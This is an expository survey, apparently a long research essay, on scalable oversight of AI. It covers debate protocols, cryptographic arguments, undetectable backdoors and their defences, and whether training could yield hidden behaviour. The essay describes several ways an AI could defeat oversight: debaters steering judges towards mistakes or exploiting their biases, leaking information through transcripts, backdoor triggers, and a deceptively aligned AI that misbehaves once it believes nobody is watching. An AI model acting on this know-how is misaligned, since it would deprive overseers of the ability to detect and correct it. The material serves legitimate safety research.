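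The record is too long to send, so the prover sends a fingerprint of it. To make the fingerprint, the prover hashes each piece of the record, scrambling it into a string of, say, 256 bits, and then keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one string is left. The checker then picks some random positions, and the prover reveals the bits there, along with the intermediate hashes that connect them to the fingerprint. For a record of a trillion bits, each position needs about forty hashes.

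If each round of questions catches a false claim half the time, a liar survives forty rounds about once in a trillion attempts. To do better, the liar would have to change the record after seeing the questions, which requires two different texts with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more texts than hashes. With a good 256-bit hash function, the best known way to find one takes about 2^128 steps.

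In 1994, Silvio Micali removed the need for a conversation between prover and verifier by having the prover compute the questions from the fingerprint. A liar can now privately try one false record after another until the questions miss the errors. With forty rounds that takes about a trillion attempts, which is feasible, but with 128 rounds it takes about 2^128. This suits an overseer because each extra round doubles the liar's work but adds only a small, fixed amount to everyone else's.

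An argument certifies only the computation. Suppose the SmartVault's camera signs every frame, and an AI runs an agreed image-recognition program on a year of footage and reports that the diamond never moved. An argument can establish that the program gave this output on those frames. But if the camera was pointing at a photograph of the vault, the report can be false even though every signature and every step of the argument is valid. A liar can therefore use a photograph to avoid the 2^128 steps of computation needed to forge an argument.

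Human judgement is a second obstacle. Kilian's method needs code for every step, and nobody has code that judges whether a contract is fair. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose inner workings can't be examined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind short proofs are false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle.

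*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for "robust" computations, whose output stays the same even if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. Random checks work here, as they do for any argument that can tolerate a few mistakes, and a few times 1/ε checks are usually enough. To stop the AI from tailoring each reply to the earlier questions, the overseer restores it to a saved state before asking the next one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) introduced the robust setting, but its protocols require more work from the overseer.

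Guan and colleagues tested their method on computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, using a small image classifier in place of a person. The checker needed a median of about 76 calls. The guarantee holds against an AI with unlimited computation, so it doesn't depend on hardness assumptions that may be weakening. But it fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't rewind.

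### Debating a complete transcript

Debate can handle human judgement without needing robustness if one of the two AIs is honest. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the first AI does the task and writes out every step. The second points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge examines only that step, asking a person if necessary, and the first AI wins if the step is correct.

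*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some steps are calculations, while others, such as deciding whether a study has clear flaws, need human judgement. One AI predicts what an expert would decide at each of the steps that need judgement, and another can challenge any one prediction.

Let T be the number of steps the task takes. By the theorem, the honest AI needs at most a constant times T log T steps. For a task of a million steps, log T is about 20. The number of times the judge consults people doesn't depend on T, and the honest AI wins even if the liar has unlimited computation.

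The honest side can do this because neither role requires it to solve anything harder than the task. If the first AI lies, its transcript contains a false step, which an honest opponent can find by redoing the work and comparing. A lying opponent has no false step to point to when the first AI is honest. A version of the theorem also covers people who don't always give the same answer. In that version, the first AI predicts how likely each answer is, and the judge tests a disputed prediction by sampling a few human answers.

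The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s gates can answer a question, a judge can decide a debate about it by reading at most log s + 3 bits. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits. The bound doesn't limit the debaters' work.

Debates of this kind are closely related to cryptographic arguments. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that if the honest opponent is efficient and liars also have limited computation, a single AI can give such an argument with the same guarantees as the debate.

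Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by writing out every step, but this can make the transcript far too long. A person must be able to judge each step, and an AI may have learned shortcuts that no person could follow, so a version people can judge may need many more steps. If it needs the square of the AI's number of steps, a million-step solution becomes a trillion-step transcript. If the debaters wrote out only the disputed parts, a liar could again break an easy question into subclaims whose flaw nobody can locate.

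### Questions with planted answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting the honest side test whether the dishonest AI can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. In a debate like the one about RSA-2048, the honest side picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest AI whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The honest side knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy can't answer correctly, the honest side can continue the debate on that question and win.

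The opponent must be able to produce questions with known answers that the dishonest AI can't tell from real ones. Sometimes producing them is hard. One such problem is to find an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a fixed value. The opponent can't plant an answer without first finding such an input, which is the problem it was trying to avoid. If the opponent can choose the value, planting is easy, because it can pick any input and use its hash as the target. The post found no general condition that separates problems where planting is easy from those where it is hard.

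A commenter asked why the dishonest AI couldn't answer "I don't know" to planted questions. That answer would count against the AI only if the planted and real questions were known to be about equally hard. According to the reply, the project had no useful way to formalise this kind of similarity, so the protocol didn't yet work.

### Estimating instead of searching

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate, which no longer asks the honest side to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong. In the current version, a debate goes like this:

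1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the right answer is yes. Alice receives a small payment that grows with how far Bob agrees with her.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims, with an agreed rule for getting from their answers to the answer to the main question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of true and false is. The protocol draws one combination at random from his probabilities, applies the rule and compares the result with his earlier figure. Alice gains the difference if she called its direction correctly and loses it if she didn't.
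4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the figure to test. The stakes rise by a fixed factor, ρ, each round.
5. In the last round the subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge, so Bob's probability is compared with the human verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In an obfuscated argument, Alice might defend a false conclusion with ten subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates are consistent, so Alice can't gain anything by comparing them.

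If a person will judge the next subclaim, Alice has to bet against Bob's figure of 90 per cent. If she picks a subclaim at random and says 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages to zero. She could profit only by knowing where the flaw was, so the difficulty of finding it no longer protects her.

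Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for debates with d levels of subclaims. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her breakdowns are stable, a condition explained below, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. So if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, she does best by answering almost every question correctly.

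Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the amount grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims per round. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs the strategy using the correct answers, which Bob doesn't have, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. AISI thinks the proof's exponential-time step is probably necessary. Some of the computational difficulty may therefore have moved from the debate to training.

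The main theorem of the original preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

Beth Barnes, whose earlier work with Christiano described obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about the problem. An overseer can always be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes had always seen the difficulty as how to accept the honest arguments that look the same.

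### Which arguments are stable?

Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and M the rule that turns answers into a conclusion. Suppose random errors change z into z′. The breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every way of producing errors that makes each single answer wrong with probability at most ε,

Pr[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

The errors may be coordinated, so someone trying to overturn the conclusion can choose which answers go wrong together.

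Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the debaters have agreed to accept the majority view. Overturning that view requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one error among the 50 is enough. If the wrong study is chosen at random, each favourable study has only a 1/50 chance of being wrong and the conclusion still always changes, so ρ is 50.

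A chain of n steps that must all be correct has a ρ of n. In a million-step proof, a dishonest Bob could call the conclusion false while giving each step a 999,999 in a million chance of being true. Alice knows he is wrong, but the largest error she can point to in any one step is a millionth. The protocol can't distinguish her from a liar with an obfuscated argument, so she loses.

Many important arguments are unstable in this way, including mathematical proofs, contracts, and claims that a program has no fatal bug. The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate uses contracts as its main example, and mentions companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point. For instance, an AI may have plenty of evidence but have misread the question at the start. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters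 could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice answers each subclaim, and loses immediately if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate moves on to it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies favour a drug when most don't. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as favourable aren't, so if Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false answer, even if he doesn't know which studies she misreported.

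A debate with d levels of subclaims exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For three levels of studies like these, where ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64, so 300 debates would expose the lie at least once with a probability of about 99 per cent. If each level had 99 subclaims, checking them all would take 970,299 human judgements. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only an average over many questions.

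This protocol works even if Alice has unlimited computation. It protects the honest side by not requiring it to do a hard search, and it doesn't rely on the liar facing one. However, it accepts only stable arguments, and better rules alone won't remove that restriction. The paper proves that a protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions needs to ask on the order of ρ^d of them.

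### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

All these debate theorems assume that people answer the final questions correctly, or at least do so on average. In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving considered what happens if people are wrong on a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

The share of questions that people answer incorrectly depends on how the questions are chosen. Suppose people are wrong about one ordinary question in a thousand. Debaters trained to win won't ask ordinary questions. Once the rules have closed off other ways to defend a false claim, it can succeed only through questions people get wrong, so training will reinforce any habit of steering towards them. If a debater always ended on such questions, the judge would be wrong every time, even with the same error rate on ordinary questions. Developers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still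 have to assume that people answer those correctly.

Irving proposed a rule that requires Alice's arguments to survive such errors. Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions with anything he likes, as long as the set covers at most a share ε of the questions over which the error rate is measured. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that withstands errors on an ε share of questions. Irving was less sure what happens when their computation is limited.

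Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone could choose ε, since many of the questions people would judge have no known right answers to compare theirs with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers, which would provide some information about ε if developers also knew how the questions were distributed. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the AI stopped making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. But this would set ε by what is useful, and the judge's true error rate might be higher.

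Another comment gives a reason for pessimism. It considers a debate about one computer program, with a judge who can tell whether any program will eventually stop. Only a tiny share of the judge's answers bear on the program being debated, so Bob can overwrite all of them and stay within his limit. Alice can then win only if she can prove her answer without the judge's help.

Wrong verdicts can also do lasting damage during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, k wrong labels lead to roughly k extra mistakes in the long run. In some debate problems, however, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes at least on the order of d × k if the judge errs k times. With d = 10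 and k = 100, that is on the order of a thousand mistakes. The proof uses problems constructed to be difficult, so wrong verdicts may do less damage in typical ones.

People's verdicts on a debate can depend on features of the arguments that have nothing to do with the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

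The experiment may overstate how much this would matter in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the jargon or the fallacy. The experiment may also understate the effect, because the manipulations came from a fixed list of four biases, while debaters trained against human judges could search for whatever works best.

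A correct verdict also doesn't rule out every kind of misbehaviour. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater can argue honestly, stay within the rules of the task and still use the transcript to disclose information that the overseer wouldn't want it to disclose.

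## What do cryptographic backdoor results prove about hidden behaviour?

Debates and random checks test the claims an AI makes, but they don't show how it would behave on an input nobody has tried. An AI might act well on every ordinary input and badly on a few special ones. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they call an input that sets it off a trigger. Cryptographers have proved that finding some triggers is as hard as forging a digital signature.

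### A trigger that testers can't produce

Paul Christiano described an imaginary AI that picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and misbehaves only when it sees a solution. A comment under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a post about trained systems that pursue goals of their own, quotes the example and explains why adversarial training would fail. In adversarial training, a second AI looks for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. The second AI could understand the first one perfectly and still find no such input, because it would have to factor RSA-2048. If someone later publishes the factors, the first AI may come across them in ordinary use and misbehave.

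This reverses the roles that the overseer and the forger have with a signature, because the overseer has to find a pair of factors that the AI can check with one multiplication.

The factors of RSA-2048 are still not publicly known. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a 270-digit challenge number with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. RSA-2048 has more than twice as many digits. In late November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, reports no public evidence for the claim.

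Testing with random inputs doesn't help either. If a random input sets off the bad behaviour with probability 2^-128, a machine that had run 10^18 tests a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 of finding it.

After a trillion clean tests, the overseer could still say with 95 per cent confidence that the AI misbehaves on fewer than 3 in a trillion inputs like those tested. That would be very reassuring if the AI received only such inputs. But someone who knows a trigger can send it on purpose, and an event such as the publication of the factors can bring a trigger into ordinary use.

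An overseer who can read the AI's weights has more options. One commenter under the post suggests altering the AI slightly, so that "if you see the factors, misbehave" becomes "misbehave", and watching what it does. The commenter admits this might wrongly condemn a harmless AI that can predict how a hostile opponent would act. Someone points out in a reply that the AI could contain the condition in scrambled form. In general it takes a lot of computation to tell whether two circuits do the same thing, so the overseer might not recognise the condition.

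### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) turns this worry into theorems. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back.

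The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one. The dishonest algorithm produces a key and a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. Anyone with the key can quickly turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two algorithms' classifiers apart with more than a negligible advantage over chance. A test with black-box access can only send the classifier inputs and see its answers, while a test with white-box access can also read the classifier's complete description.

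The black-box theorem states that if a secure digital signature scheme exists, any classifier has a backdoored version that differs from the original on some inputs. Without the key, an efficient algorithm that can freely query both versions has only a negligible chance of finding even one of those inputs. The backdoored version must therefore be almost exactly as accurate as the original, since otherwise ordinary test data would reveal a disagreement.

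Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that triggers need not reveal the key. Even someone who has seen many triggers of their own choosing can't make a new one. If the bank caught one of the company's customers, it could block that application, but doing so wouldn't help it find the next one.

This theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is a weak assumption by cryptographic standards and is enough to build secure signature schemes. In Impagliazzo's terms, the theorem holds in Minicrypt as well as Cryptomania. However, it does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from a bank that reads the model's weights.

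The white-box theorems cover that case, but only for two kinds of simple network. One is produced by Random Fourier Features, a 2007 algorithm that passes data through randomly chosen waves and learns how to weigh the results. The other has a single hidden layer of random units. Even with the whole network, the training data and the random numbers used in training, the bank has no efficient way to tell whether either kind contains a backdoor.

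The two results rest on different assumptions. The result for Random Fourier Features assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, as do the encryption schemes of Regev and Peikert. The result for the other family assumes that it is hard on average to detect a planted clique, a group of dots hidden in a random network and all joined to one another. Arora and colleagues made a similar assumption about a bank concealing bad loans.

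Neither kind of network is much like a modern deep network. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, which is fair if the detector must work on every classifier. Their result leaves open whether a detector could work on another type of network or catch a less carefully planted backdoor. Researchers have also published cryptographic backdoors for language models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such backdoors need more control over a model than labelled training examples can provide.

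### Why this makes robustness hard to certify

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Developers want to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that it has no adversarial examples, but undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to this.

Suppose an ideal training algorithm always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and a backdoored version of it produces classifiers that no efficient test can distinguish from them. The backdoored classifiers are not robust, because anyone with the key can find an adversarial example close to any input. An efficient program that certified the robust classifiers and rejected the others would therefore distinguish the two, so no such program can exist.

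The argument applies to any robust training algorithm, existing or future, that has an undetectable backdoor. It leaves open whether some kinds of classifier can be certified. If developers had a reliable white-box certificate for the classifiers that an algorithm produces, that algorithm could have no white-box undetectable backdoor of this kind. A certifier can also avoid wrong approvals by approving only the classifiers it is sure about, but it would then have to refuse some robust ones.

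The bank might try to get rid of a backdoor without looking for it, by asking for a cryptographic argument that the company ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. But the white-box theorems hold even if the company runs that algorithm faithfully on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers. The bank would have to supply those numbers itself, or otherwise make sure that nobody had chosen them. The bank must also be able to specify the algorithm, so this approach doesn't help if it hired the company for its expertise in designing one.

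Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive a little further training of the model. They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before classifying it. This works if the bank knows roughly how much a trigger differs from an ordinary input, and if the classifier's answers are stable under noise. A company that knew how much noise to expect could plan for it, and adding enough noise to be safe might make the classifier useless on ordinary applications.

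### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a better defence for some problems. It compares the defence to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

They start from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last three digits, but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong, scattered at random. To find 270 + 580 without relying on the program's answer to that sum, a user picks a random number, say 413. The user has the program compute 270 + 413 and 580 − 413, then add the results, 683 and 167. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, and the total is then 850. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the majority answer. About a hundred repetitions reduce the error from 15 per cent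 to roughly 1 per cent.

The user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong. The forger in the toy signature scheme used the same idea, turning one particular message into a random one with a random r. Here randomising helps the defender, because an attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular question has little control over the answers to random ones.

To apply this to a trained model, the defender has to know something about the true answers. If those answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, the defender can work out a clean answer for one input from the model's answers on several random inputs. Each random input looks like an ordinary one, so the model probably answers it correctly. Using random inputs is safer than adding noise to the original input, because a company could corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs without noticeably reducing its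 overall accuracy.

The defender can produce an entire clean model for another class of problems, in which the true answers are close to what the paper calls a Fourier-heavy function. Fourier-heavy functions include those that depend on only a few features of the input, and shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of questions.

All of these methods use black-box access, and they work even if the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable. They assume nothing about the suspect model that the defender can't check. They guarantee cleaned answers that are essentially those of a model produced independently of the suspect one. These answers are accurate on average, but any one of them could still be wrong.

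The paper also shows that no such method can work for every distribution of data, and describes its results as preliminary. The condition on the true answers is the main difficulty for an overseer. A bank might reasonably believe that loan risk follows a fairly simple formula, but nobody has a simple formula for whether a plan will leave the SmartVault's diamond on its pedestal.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

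An overseer may not need to decide in advance whether a model has a backdoor. It might be enough to recognise a trigger when one arrives and refuse to act on the model's answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

1. The attacker picks an original function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
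2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's complete description.

A class of functions is defendable if some defender nearly always wins. The trigger has to be random because otherwise an attacker could take any two functions that rarely disagree, use an input where they disagree as the trigger, and call either one the original. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the altered one.

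If the defender has unlimited computation, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "yes if the temperature is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule says yes to 10 degrees and no to 20. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the one-half that comes from guessing.

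The defender trains a fresh function on the suspect function's answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion. If the defender uses about a million random inputs, the chance that any of them falls where f and f* disagree is at most about one in a thousand. The fresh function is therefore almost always trained on answers that f would also have given, and it is wrong on at most about one in a thousand random inputs. If it disagrees with the suspect function on a newly arrived input, that input is probably the trigger. Training many fresh functions and taking a vote reduces the chance of error further.

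This strategy may need far too much computation. If the functions in a class can be learned efficiently from examples, an efficient defence also exists. But for circuits of polynomial size, which can represent essentially anything a neural network can, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions. The main one is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. The altered circuit can agree with the original on every input except the trigger, and a defender with limited computation still does only negligibly better than guessing.

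A defender with unlimited computation could easily catch the same backdoor. The VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially with the input length n, while a single trigger makes up 1/2^n of the possible inputs, so the VC dimension multiplied by that fraction is tiny. A defender with limited computation has the same information and fails only because using it takes too long.

Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. One example is decision trees of polynomial size, when all inputs are equally likely. Defending them takes only as long as running the tree once, because the defender can count the yes-or-no questions an input goes through before the tree gives an answer. Suppose the original tree has a thousand endpoints and the altered tree may differ from it on at most 2^-40 of inputs. Only about one random input in a thousand takes 20 or more questions in the original tree.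 If the trigger took fewer than 20 in both trees, the two would disagree on every input with the same answers to those questions, which would be more than 2^-40 of inputs. The trigger must therefore nearly always take at least 20 questions in the altered tree, and the defender can treat any input that does so as suspicious.

This defence examines how the function computes its answer rather than learning what the answer should be. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and leave open how widely they apply. Nobody has found a similar sign of hidden behaviour that works in general for neural networks, though an overseer could hope for one.

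The two approaches to defence make nearly opposite assumptions about what the attacker controls. In the hand-washing paper, the attacker chooses which input to corrupt but has no control over the true answers. In the defendability game, the attacker chooses the function and the distribution, but the trigger is random. A deceptive AI might benefit from both true answers that follow no simple formula and a trigger that suits it.

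### From planted backdoors to deceptive AI

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the Alignment Research Center studied this game because the altered function resembles a deceptively aligned AI. Such an AI works out what its training rewards and performs well unless it sees signs that it is no longer in training. It behaves like an AI that is safe on every input until it gets an input with those signs, and then it behaves very differently. The safe AI corresponds to the original function, the deceptive AI to the altered function, and the signs to the trigger.

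If the safe and deceptive versions often disagreed during training, training would correct the difference. The Center therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension. Under that assumption, a defender with unlimited computation would nearly always win the game.

However, the winning strategy relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive AI's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Training a fresh model may not help either, because whatever made the first model deceptive could also make the second deceptive. The Center expects other methods that favour "normal" functions to have this problem too, since deceptive strategies might be among the simple and general ones that such methods favour.

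These theorems show that an undetectable backdoor can exist, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce one. In the theorems, a person plants the backdoor, which is the biggest weakness in the analogy to deceptive alignment. That attacker knows cryptography, wants to hide something and can choose a function that hides it. Deceptive alignment would come from ordinary training, so the analogy has to treat the training process as the attacker. An attacker with no restrictions always wins the game, and the Center admits that any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

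A person who plants a backdoor can keep the key and send triggers whenever they like. An AI that became deceptive during training would, by default, have no one to send it triggers. It would need a trigger that arises without anyone sending it deliberately, such as the factors of RSA-2048 or evidence that its developers are no longer watching.

This difference also gives the overseer an advantage. In the theorem about circuits, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart. Developers can't demand the key from a hostile company, but they can record everything that happens when they train their own model. The Center suggests that this record might make it feasible to detect deception even when the finished model is thoroughly scrambled, though it doesn't have a method for doing so. It also warns that models can be scrambled without anyone intending it, because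 most trained networks are already very hard for people to understand.

### Hardness on the deceiver's side

In all of these results, computational hardness protects whoever hides the behaviour. The overseer has to search for a trigger, or for a difference between two models, that the attacker already knows. The assumptions that make a camera's signature hard to forge also make it hard to tell whether the AI monitoring its footage has a backdoor. If P equalled NP, an overseer with a program that recognised bad behaviour could efficiently find an input that caused it, if one existed.

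Advances in code-breaking can therefore help with this kind of oversight. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't published the details, but *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's head, who had been briefed, telling people to assume that anything using RSA is affected. If RSA is affected, testers with access to these findings may be able to produce some triggers of the kind Christiano describes before the public can.

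This wouldn't refute the theorems. The black-box theorem works with any secure signature scheme, and Anthropic and OpenAI report that their findings don't affect the American government's post-quantum standards. The lattice problems behind one of the white-box theorems have also so far resisted attack by ordinary computers. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic's separate work on lattices produced no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. It did produce a quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure, but that attack is far too slow to use against the current standards. For lattices without that structure, the work strengthened the case that the problems are hard, and therefore that a backdoor can stay hidden.

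## Could ordinary training produce behaviour hidden by cryptographic hardness?

Someone who plants a cryptographic backdoor already knows the secret and writes it into the model. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to improve its scores on examples. It can only produce hidden behaviour that this search finds, and cryptographers design their functions to make such searches fail.

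### Functions that examples don't reveal

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning that theorists still use. An algorithm sees random inputs x, each labelled with the value V(x) of an unknown function, and produces a rule h for predicting the labels of new inputs. It learns a class of functions if, for every V in the class and any small error ε, it usually finds a rule with

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε.

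Valiant saw from the start that some functions are quick to compute but can't be learned by any efficient algorithm. Pseudorandom functions are an example. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function, but to everyone else its values look random. Servedio (2025) explains the argument in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Nobody can predict a truly random function on new inputs better than by chance, so an efficient algorithm that predicted a pseudorandom function would distinguish it from a random one, which no efficient test can do.

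Michael Kearns and Valiant reached a similar conclusion from public-key encryption. With the toy public numbers 3233 and 17, anyone can encrypt 65 by raising it to the power 17 and taking the remainder after dividing by 3233, which is 2790. Since 2790 decrypts to 65, this gives a labelled example of decryption to an eavesdropper, who can make as many more as they like. If an efficient algorithm could learn to decrypt from such examples, the encryption would be insecure.

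A neural network could still contain a function of this kind, but the right weights would be difficult to find. Servedio describes a theorem that, if factoring certain numbers is hard, circuits of majority-vote units can compute pseudorandom functions with only five layers.

These results depend on unproved assumptions, and all of them would fail if P equalled NP. In 2014 three theorists based several of them on a new assumption about random logic puzzles, and another group soon proved that assumption false. The results also depend on which inputs the learner sees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that they show only that some assumption about the data is necessary, not that practical networks are impossible to train.

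### What gradient descent finds

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that would reduce the error fastest. Researchers often test the limits of gradient descent with parity. The parity of a set of bits is 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the inputs are random strings of 30 bits, and each label is the parity of the bits at four unknown positions. There are 27,405 ways to choose the positions. A learner who guesses three correctly and one wrongly predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell from the accuracy that the guess was nearly right.

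Gradient descent can still solve small cases. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits in strings of 10 to 30 bits, and all of them could learn within 100,000 steps. With n bits in the string and k that matter, the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the proven minimum for a broad class of methods that learn from averages over examples. The error usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell suddenly. Before it fell, the network was already making progress that the error didn't show, because the gradient contained a faint signal of which bits mattered.

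This trace shrinks quickly as the number of relevant bits grows. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that, for a standard network with one hidden layer, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of relevant bits. This holds even for the parity of the whole string, where every bit is relevant and there are no positions to find. A small network can compute that parity exactly, and the school method for solving simultaneous equations finds the relevant bits from about as many examples as the string has bits. Gradient descent can therefore fail to learn functions that other methods learn easily. Some networks can learn any parity by gradient descent, but only because they are contrived to carry out the school method.

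A function that looks random can still be learned through training. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained models to predict number generators that pass statistical tests of randomness but aren't meant for cryptography. The models succeeded on generators with up to 2^22 internal states. At that size, they needed to see about 1,024 outputs, which is half the square root of the number of states. They also had to train on smaller generators before they could learn the largest ones. The default generator in NumPy, a popular programming library, has 2^128 states. If the same pattern held, a model would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs to predict it.

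Training is much more effective when the data include the intermediate steps as well as the answer. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained models on the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples gave the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the models' default answers were still no better than chance. But accuracy rose to 100 per cent almost immediately once the researchers rewarded correct answers. The models had already learned to work through the steps and did so about a quarter of the time. Those attempts were usually right, so the rewards made them more common.

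The same applies to any function that is quick to compute, if the training data include suitable intermediate steps. Hardness of learning is therefore a strong obstacle only when the data contain just the inputs and the answers.

### Installing a trigger means learning it

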